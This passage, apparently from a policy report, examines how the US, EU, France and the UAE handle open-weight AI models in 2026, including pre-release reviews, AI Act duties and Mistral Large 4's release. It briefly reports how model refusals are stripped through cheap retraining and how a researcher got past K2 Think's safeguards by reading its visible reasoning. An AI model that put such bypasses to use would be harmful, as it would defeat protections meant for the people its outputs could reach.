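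The model in an American AI export package does not have to be open. A package with a closed model could still give Washington more leverage than a free download, because the buyer comes to rely on American chips and cloud services. In Malaysia, access to Nvidia's chips mattered far more than anyone's model. Alibaba already combines free models with paid cloud services, so the American and Chinese methods are more alike than the two countries' rhetoric suggests.

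### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a way to test the most capable models before release. On 4 August, officials presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies at the White House. They did not publish it, so public accounts rely on people who attended or heard about the meeting. The fullest accounts, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* and Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describe a process with four main steps.

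1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The tests behind the decision may be classified.
2. The developer of a covered model may submit it to the government for up to 30 days before release, ideally in a nearly final version.
3. During the review the model stays in a high-security environment. Its guardians log who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access.
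4. Officials from several agencies examine it, and unnamed "trusted partners" get early access.

Submission is voluntary, but Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report for Chinese readers based on American media, notes that some in the industry think skipping the review is risky. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Companies had reason to see it that way because the government had just shown what it could do to a closed model.

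### The cut-off of Anthropic's models

In June the government used export controls to cut foreign users off from Anthropic's most capable models, which in effect forced two of those models off the market. The ban, which had ended by early August, showed foreign governments that their access to a closed American model depends on Washington as well as on the company that sells it.

An order can cut off access to a closed model for a hospital in an allied country as quickly as for a hostile army, but it would not affect weights the hospital had already downloaded. This gave governments a new reason to prefer open models, besides price and privacy.

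Andrew Ng argued that the cut-off pushed governments towards open weights, but the cut-off's effect on actual use is harder to find. Many developers abroad had already moved to Chinese models, so the cut-off probably strengthened the case for a choice they were making for other reasons.

The August framework left foreign governments with a similar worry. Axios could not establish whether any of them would count as trusted partners. The administration still had not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner's list of open questions included whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

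American open models could have answered this worry as well as Chinese ones could, since nobody can withdraw them either. Each restriction on closed models therefore makes open models more useful for winning influence, whoever publishes them. In the worked example at the start, a restriction raises D, the releaser's diplomatic gain, without changing how dangerous the model is. If the government checks only closed models, it does not examine the releases that gain the most appeal abroad.

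### Why officials left open models out

According to Axios, the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. Officials also included a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. "State-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" are not clearly defined, but "closed-source" is clear without a definition, so Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI can publish weights without entering the process.

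Officials did not give a public reason. People who followed the talks have suggested four, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as saying that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The timing fits his view. The framework came eleven days after the industry's open letter. It also came a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two of his cabinet secretaries, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Nvidia had much to gain from the exemption. But Nolan found that some smaller labs feared it would lead customers to choose closed models because the government had reviewed them. An optional review for open models would have met that concern.

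Competition with China is a likely motive, given the Action Plan's language about geostrategic value. *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, in The News, reports that a US congressional advisory body had warned that China's open models give it a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage". On that account, Chinese factories and logistics networks that adopt the models produce data that improves later models. A 30-day review would delay American releases while Chinese labs published freely, though the delay would be short compared with the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones in hacking tests.

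The White House has also been less consistent about the value of open weights than the Action Plan implies. In August it published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which names 15 critical technology areas. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the 24-page strategy mentions neither open weights nor open-source software development. The omission is weak evidence of inconsistency, because officials described the lists as incomplete and still had to produce a separate AI plan.

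Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Companies take part to keep the government's goodwill, which a Beijing lab has little reason to seek. This explains well why a voluntary American scheme does not cover Chinese models, but not why it exempts American open models, whose developers attended the meeting and need that goodwill as much as anyone.

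Xinhua reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that open models might have to undergo review later if their abilities jump. That would be a sensible rule, since in August the best American open models were well behind the best closed ones. But a capability threshold alone would exempt weaker models. By adding "closed-source" to the definition, officials also exempted any future open model that reaches the frontier, unless they change the definition first.

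Competition and industry lobbying therefore explain the exemption better than low risk does, though low risk may have made it easy to accept. The exemption is also hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because review before release matters most when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

Mitchell reports that officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering adding open models. By early December there was no public sign that they had done so. By then the administration had turned its attention to the Chinese models that American companies were already using.

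### Distillation charges and other responses to Chinese models

Washington's main accusation against Chinese labs is distillation, in which a developer sends a closed model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This copies some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. On 16 April 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) combined the charge with evidence on banned chips. Later that month Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The State Department then began raising the subject with foreign governments.

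In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found them guilty of such theft. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the Americans of politicising trade and technology.

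Using fake accounts to get round a company's access rules is an offence against that company, whatever one thinks of distillation in general. But a lawfully trained model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous to publish, so the accusation gives officials a reason to punish a lab but no reason to test its models. The accusation is more clearly useful in diplomacy, because China gets less credit for giving its models away if foreign governments come to regard them as stolen.

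Officials have considered several other measures. By late November they had not restricted or punished any Chinese developer over its open models, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026).

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions for distillation | Chinese developers | Bessent raised the possibility in July |
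| Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which Americans need a licence to export | Chinese developers and American firms that deal with them | The Commerce Department weighed wider use, and Z.AI (Zhipu) is already listed |
| Liability for breaches | American companies that host Chinese models | The administration considered an executive order in 2025 |
| Disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | The Treasury and the White House science office discussed it in November |
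| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and contractors | House committees called for one in 2025 and again in 2026 |

The Entity List does little to restrict open-weight models. Z.AI was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 in June, and Americans could download the model like anyone else. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are the most promising of these, because liability would give them a reason to look for abuse. Criminals who run a model on their own machines would escape all five measures the paper discusses.

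Under the disclosure plan, companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of these models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Officials' wish for good relations with China, like their wish to compete with it, led them towards a light measure. The notices would tell customers where a model came from, but not what harm it could do if misused.

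A ban on federal purchases has been under discussion since at least April 2025, when the Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" and recommended one, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. In September 2026 Reuters found that a US government website was using one of Alibaba's models to let the public search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

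### The House chairs' report of November 2026

On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China (2026) titled its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*.

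The investigators documented substantial use of Chinese models by US companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that adapted Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere had built its main model on one of Moonshot's, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

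Garbarino and Moolenaar fear a repeat of the costly removal of Huawei's equipment from American networks. They quote an order from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who recommend cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These quotations are good evidence that some in Beijing want other countries to depend on Chinese AI.

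The companies' answers are weaker evidence of dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could replace the models in most other uses almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them. Both run the models in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The developers therefore have little to threaten these companies with, apart from withholding their next model.

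The chairmen's points about misuse are more serious. They write that in September an American developer found that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. They add that someone could strip away its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and conclude that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The five-month gap is within the range that UK AISI measured in the summer, so the lag had hardly changed, but the open model now had an ability that a leading lab had judged too dangerous for general release.

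They also cite attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacks are strong evidence that criminals use such models. Whether the attacker would have failed without an open model depends on what closed models would have allowed.

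*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) cites Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, who praises the report for identifying the risk of not competing seriously in low-cost open models. The chairmen's main answer is also to compete in such models. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models are inside a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* adds that they asked Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computers and to have agencies use those developers' products.

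The case for competing supports American open models, but the concern about misuse applies to them too. If a model as capable as Z.AI's is dangerous because anyone can cheaply remove its safeguards, an American open model of the same ability is dangerous for the same reason. Buying American would protect companies from Chinese influence over their software, but it would not protect a bank from an attacker who downloads an American model. Systematic evaluation would therefore be as useful for the models the chairmen want to subsidise as for those they want to exclude.

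### The summits with Xi, the Accord and the bills in Congress

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026. The main result for AI was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). There is no public sign that the two leaders agreed on anything about open weights, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the unresolved questions. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump was notably warm. The House chairs made their appeal for American open models hours after he returned.

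A dialogue between the two governments could still become useful. A threshold for open releases would bind developers in only one country unless the other adopted it too, and officials can't compare thresholds without meeting regularly. This is one of the harder subjects they could choose, because each government would have to accept limits on something it uses to gain influence abroad.

Five days after Xi's visit, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Four of the six, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, publish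 open-weight models, so an auditor might examine their release decisions. But none of the dated steps requires a model to pass a test before its weights become public.

In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Other proposals in Congress concern frontier models in general. The newsletter Transformer compared three of them in early December, when none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

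Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If it covered open-weight models, the government could block the release of weights, which no current US rule allows. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability is a difficult question for open weights, because someone else may have retrained the model before it did any harm. If developers were liable for altered copies, they would have a strong reason to test how easily someone could alter their models.

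Businesses that use open models are already lobbying to keep access to them. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had appealed to lawmakers, citing lower costs among the benefits of open models.

### Safer American open models, or restriction?

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US government should pay for safer American open models as a way to combine influence and safety. He accepts that open models carry dangers of their own, but thinks banning American ones would be a big mistake because Chinese models would continue to spread.

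- The government would promise a payment, in total tens of billions of dollars, to developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies.
- Agencies that benefit from adapting and hosting their own models would prefer secure American open ones when they buy.
- Closed labs would sell distillation rights, so that American open labs could lawfully train on the best models' outputs.

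Hedlin argues for American leadership partly because the United States has the resources to research ways of removing dangerous abilities from models and building safeguards that users can't easily strip out. He cites estimates that the country has about 75% of the world's computing capacity and produced 59 significant models in 2025, against China's 35. He compares sharing these methods with China to sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

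The nuclear comparison fails for misuse. Reactor operators want to prevent meltdowns, so they will install better safety systems, but someone who wants to attack a bank will choose whichever model helps most. Less safe Chinese models would still be available to attackers, so better American models would mainly win over law-abiding users. The safety methods would reduce misuse only if Chinese labs adopted them too. Moonshot did something similar when it filtered hacking data from K3.1 Pro.

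His other argument is stronger. If both countries publish frontier open models, a joint safety standard would burden them about equally. An American proposal to limit open weights would look like an attack on Chinese industry if the United States had no such models. The argument depends on the two governments then negotiating a standard. If they did not, the world would have two sources of strong open models and no joint standard.

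The promised payment is the most useful idea for release norms because it rewards caution. Suppose, using invented numbers in the terms of the earlier worked example, that a release brings a developer 3 units of gain, and that the developer bears a tenth of a possible harm of 100 units. A risky version has a 5% chance of causing the harm, so the developer expects to keep 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A safer version has a 1% chance but costs 1 unit to make, which leaves 3 − 1 − 0.1 = 1.9. The developer publishes the risky version, even though the safer one would reduce the world's expected harm by 4 units. A payment above 0.6 for the safer version reverses the choice.

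The scheme's success would depend on its safety criteria. Testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests would reward safeguards that an attacker can remove for a few thousand dollars, so the government would have to retrain each candidate model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer whose model failed could still release it without the payment. Selling distillation rights would also spread frontier abilities, including dangerous ones, to open models faster unless the seller filtered the outputs.

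The case for restriction, including Amodei's call for mandatory testing, rests on those remaining risks. The usual objection is that American rules would not apply to foreign models. This is a good argument against a general ban, because blocking an American model that is weaker than a freely available Chinese one would prevent little harm. It is a weaker argument against a rule that covers only American models more dangerous than any open model already published. Releasing such a model would add risk regardless of what Chinese labs had already released, and the government has the power to prevent it.

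Hedlin's payments and a narrow testing rule could therefore work together, with the payments making safe open releases more profitable and the rule covering releases for which no payment was enough. As of early December, Washington had adopted neither, though its closed-model review already provided much of the necessary machinery.

### The three questions

The US government did not require anyone to assess an open model before release. It created a voluntary review of up to 30 days for the most capable closed models and exempted open ones, leaving developers to run their own tests. CAISI did test some Chinese open models, including Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

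Under federal policy, developers decided whether to release open models, so a test result could not stop a release. But in June the government forced Anthropic to take closed models off the market, so it was willing to intervene when it thought the danger was great enough.

The Action Plan gives influence abroad as a reason for supporting open models. So of the cases covered so far, the United States comes closest to the suspected pattern, in which a government promotes open models for influence and exempts them from its checks. Industry lobbying could instead explain this pattern, as could the low added risk that American open models posed when officials exempted them.

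## Open models in the European Union, France and the United Arab Emirates

In August 2026, American officials exempted open models from their pre-release review, however capable the models are. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties, but only if their models fall below the level it treats as a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the whole EU. France, home of Europe's leading open-model developer, Mistral, tried in 2023 to keep binding duties on such models out of the Act. The United Arab Emirates has no comparable law and funds its open models largely with public money.

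### What the AI Act spares open models

The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and applies to any developer that offers one in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Article 53 sets four basic duties, in force since 2 August 2025. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for regulators;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
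- adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page exempts developers from the duties on technical documentation and on information for other companies if the model has a free and open-source licence and they publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists Article 54(6), which exempts foreign developers of open models from appointing a representative in the EU. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk because, under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt them.

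The exemption therefore covers only paperwork. Below the systemic-risk level, these articles don't require any developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, whether its weights are open or closed. The exemption spares open-source developers from having to show regulators any tests they ran.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence counts as open only if it grants all the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, according to *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The guidelines' examples of disqualifying terms include a ban on commercial use, restrictions above a certain number of users, and a requirement to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses. Meta's Llama licences and Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence contain terms of this kind, so some of the most widely known open-weight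 models don't qualify as open.

Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, based on criteria such as its abilities or number of users. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and attack.

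A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Those who sign promise to examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though each developer sets its own threshold. The code also addresses open models by requiring developers to consider how well their safeguards would withstand retraining, given how they plan to release the model.

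The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order developers to restrict or recall them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply, and Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* gives August 2027 as their deadline for publishing training-data summaries. In early December 2026, it was too early to tell how firmly the Commission would use these powers.

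The amendments that lawmakers debated in 2026 came from the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package it proposed in November 2025 to simplify digital rules. For AI, the Commission mainly wanted to postpone duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It did not propose changing the open-source exemption or the 10^25 threshold.

### One model on both sides of the threshold

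Suppose a hypothetical model has a fully open licence and 49 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token, so training on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 49 billion × 20 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^24 operations. Training on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

| Duty | Trained on 20 trillion tokens | Trained on 40 trillion tokens |
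|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is foreign | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, adversarial testing and reduction of systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | Yes |

The licence is the same in both columns. If the developer used a licence that did not meet the Commission's definition, the first two answers in the middle column would change to yes, but the developer would still have no duty to test.

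Mistral Large 4, the company's main model since October 2026, has this many active parameters, and whether it crossed the threshold can be estimated from its training hardware. Mistral reports using 3,800 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) puts the training time at roughly two months. Each processor can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the cluster could have performed at most about 4.9 × 10^25 operations in that time. The model crossed the threshold if the processors averaged more than about a fifth of their peak speed, which large training runs usually exceed. Large 4 is therefore probably a systemic-risk model under the law. Its predecessor, Large 3, probably was not, since Mistral lists it as a "General Purpose AI Model" with no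 mention of systemic risk.

### The 2023 paper and Mistral's influence on the law

These duties were nearly left out of the law. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding rules on foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models. In November, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing these rules. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, which would at first carry no penalties. Developers would publish model cards describing what their models could do and where they failed.

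The paper was partly industrial policy. France's Mistral, founded that April, and Germany's Aleph Alpha both lobbied against strict rules. Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Supporters argued that heavy duties would leave Europe dependent on American companies, which could afford the lawyers needed to comply. President Emmanuel Macron was still making this argument days after the December deal, warning that Europe might regulate things it would no longer invent.

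The three governments got part of what they wanted. The final law includes the open-source exemption and places light duties on most models, with heavier ones only above the threshold. Mistral's models at the time were well below it. But the safety duties are binding and carry fines, which the joint paper had opposed. In February 2024, weeks after governments approved the text, Mistral launched a strong closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Members of the European Parliament complained that the need for a European, open alternative had been a convenient argument.

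Mistral's later conduct is just as mixed. In early July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. About a week later Mistral said it would sign the code of practice, and Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI* dates the company's signature to July. Meta refused to sign. Signing gives the Commission a written standard to hold a developer to, but does not add to the developer's duties under Article 55.

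The code also requires a safety framework, like the one Mistral had failed to publish by the Seoul deadline. The developer sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each systemic-risk model, and publishes a summary only where that helps to manage the risk. Regulators may therefore know much about Large 4's risks that the public doesn't. This is a weakness for a release norm, because other developers and foreign governments can't learn from checks that aren't made public.

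Mistral publishes little documentation. The European Open Source AI Index found that the company's model card only linked to a blog post and that no datasheet described the training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosure about its web crawling. Disclosing training data is a separate matter from misuse, but a developer that filters dangerous material out of its data, as Moonshot did, can only get credit for it by describing the data.

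### The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral released Large 4 through a public API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Mistral said that between those dates, security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities were attacking the model to find its weaknesses, using a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This is closer to a staged release than Moonshot's eleven-day wait for K3, because selected testers had a less restricted model than the public did. The testers' version resembles what an attacker would have after removing the model's refusals.

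The early testing was less useful because Mistral had announced the month of release before the tests began and kept training the model while they were under way. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. Unless testers repeated their work at the end, they examined a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company described its early testers only as governments and enterprises, so outsiders can't ask them what they found.

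Mistral published cybersecurity test results with the weights. The model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three public sets of harmful prompts, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It scored 51% on the Cyber Index, a measure by the testing firm Artificial Analysis of how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs software flaws. A detailed technical report was to follow, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a German news article.

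The refusal rate is a weak measure for an open model because a little retraining can remove the refusals, as with Kimi K2.5. A test of Large 4 after such retraining, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, would have been much more informative. KIberblick also reports that Mistral had noticed since the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and planned to tighten its safeguards over the coming months. Mistral therefore knew of a danger when it released the weights, and an open release is the only kind in which later repairs do not reach the people most likely to cause harm.

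The marginal risk argument supports Mistral's release of Large 4. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called it the best open model for cyber tasks. But the company's own chart gives higher Cyber Index scores to two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%). Attackers could already choose one of these, so the release probably added little risk. The same scores that support this safety defence count against Mistral's reputation for security.

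Mistral also markets Large 4 on how rarely it refuses requests. Some leading closed models score near zero on a test that requires reproducing a real flaw and then repairing it, because they refuse the task. Large 4 attempts it, which defenders need. Attackers also begin by reproducing the flaw, so the low refusal rate is also a hazard.

Mistral emphasizes influence when it explains the release. Stock called it "a turning point for Europe" and questioned whether companies could trust Chinese models, which Beijing might one day restrict. He also argued that nobody can cut off access to public weights the way Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models in June. Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that letting Anthropic's Mythos scan the French army's code would create an almost irreversible dependency, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. He added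 that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws. If so, they would be as dangerous as a model that Anthropic had thought too risky for general release, and anyone could download them.

Most of this concerns independence rather than leverage over others. A French ministry that runs Large 4 on its own machines gains freedom from Washington and Beijing, but this does not obviously give Paris power over anyone. Mistral also has a commercial interest. Under its licence, any company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Mistral before using Large 4 commercially. That includes European cloud companies, which are an important part of the sovereignty Mistral promises. The same clause probably disqualifies Large 4 from the AI Act's open-source exemption, so Mistral would have to give regulators the documentation even if the model were below the threshold.

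### Falcon and K2 Think

The UAE has a small population, ample money and energy, and a government that wants the country to be known for making advanced technology as well as buying it. Its best-known open models are the Falcon series from the Technology Innovation Institute, the research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council. Falcon 40B led Hugging Face's ranking of open models for a time in mid-2023. The institute first wanted royalties from businesses that earned over $1 million using the model, but dropped the royalties within days. In 2024 the council announced a Falcon Foundation to support open models, with a pledge of $300 million.

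The institute followed with Falcon 180B in September 2023. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, by the same calculation as above, which was well under the EU's threshold. The licence required separate permission to sell hosted access, as Mistral's does now. Safety documentation was limited. In the model cards, the institute warned that Falcon carried the biases of web text and advised users to assess the risks and add their own guardrails before using it. As in Singapore, a state-funded developer left the safety work to the people who downloaded the model. Like Mistral, the institute missed the deadline for the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

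The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and G42, a technology company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, released K2 Think in September 2025. The model is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Its developers presented the 32-billion-parameter model as proof that a small system could reason as well as much larger ones. Less of it was developed in the UAE than the launch suggested, because they had built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A second version, released in January 2026, used a base model that the university had trained itself.

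The K2 Think developers published safety scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.83 for refusing high-risk content, 0.89 for staying safe over a conversation, 0.72 for resisting attempts to trick it, and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. Within hours of the launch, a researcher at the security firm Adversa AI got past the refusals by reading the model's visible reasoning, which revealed the internal rules that had blocked each attempt. None of the scores measures how much the model would help someone build a weapon, though a small model based on a public Qwen release was unlikely to add much.

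G42's safety framework, published in February 2025, is a more serious document than either model's and sets thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks. The founder of the safety organisation SaferAI says in Campos (2025), *The EU Code of Practice*, that his group co-wrote the framework. METR's comparison of published safety policies covers G42 but not Mistral. G42 depends on American chips and had dropped Chinese suppliers to reassure Washington, so it had good reason to look careful. Its wish for foreign approval seems to have encouraged a written commitment, much as foreign scrutiny may have done at Moonshot. Falcon became known through rankings and downloads, neither of which depended on safety tests.

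### Does a limit on the exemption protect safety checks?

The EU's exemption for open models excludes the most heavily trained ones, whose developers still have a legal duty to test them. A developer knows roughly before training begins whether its model will be excluded, and a national champion can't escape the duty by releasing its model openly. Without this limit, the exemption would cover the models that most need checking, and it would cover more capable models as open models improve. If the estimate of the computing power used to train Mistral's Large 4 is right, France's favoured company now has to do the testing that France had wanted to leave to self-regulation.

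The threshold is based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. R1, the open model that did most to change the politics of AI, would not have triggered the presumption. Large 4 probably does, although by KIberblick's figures it scores only 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 59 for the leading closed model and 32 for two Chinese open models.

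Critics who worry about misuse add that the duties suit closed models better than open ones. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds gaps in both the Act and the code because many standard protections stop working once the weights are out, and it recommends that regulators evaluate and control particular high-risk abilities instead of whole models. The Commission's power to recall a model is also weaker once the weights are out. Someone who strips out a model's refusals takes on no duties, because under the guidelines a person who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

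Developers of open models object to the Act for several reasons. The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the related exception for AI systems "surprisingly limited", and the strict definition of an open licence excludes companies that need some income from their models. Above the computing threshold, a small European laboratory has the same duties as Google, although it has fewer staff to test its model and cannot monitor how people use it. As computing gets cheaper, the fixed threshold will also cover more models that are far from the frontier and add little risk.

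Defenders of the Act can fairly point out that the Commission may designate a dangerous model below the threshold, accept a developer's evidence that one above it is harmless, and move the threshold. All three depend on officials being able to judge a model's abilities and doing so before the weights are public. The complaint about cost is strongest for monitoring, which an open developer can't do, and weakest for testing, which it can do before release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether, and that clear thresholds for release would make such a backlash less likely. That argument should appeal to supporters of openness. *Beyond the Binary* likewise treats selective openness now as a way to keep safe openness possible later.

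A better trigger would combine the two measures. Developers would have to test their models if they used enough computing power, and the results would determine whether they could publish them. The code of practice comes close to this for its signatories, but it has no published threshold that outsiders could check, and it gives developers in Hangzhou or Beijing no reason to sign.

### The three questions

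EU law requires developers to assess the risks of models above the systemic-risk threshold, whether open or closed. Mistral had outsiders test Large 4 before releasing the weights, but it mainly published scores for hacking ability and refusals. In the UAE, K2 Think was released with modest safety scores, and Falcon's developers left most of the safety work to users.

Under the code of practice, signatories should not release a model after a bad result, and the Commission has been able to intervene since August 2026. Mistral set the release month in advance and went ahead with the release after noticing that the model could help attackers. In the UAE, only G42 had a written threshold, and there is no public sign that G42 has ever held back a model.

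Mistral and its French supporters said openly that they wanted European independence, and the UAE wanted recognition as a maker of AI. The joint paper of 2023 is the clearest case of governments arguing against binding checks to help a national industry, but the checks still became law.
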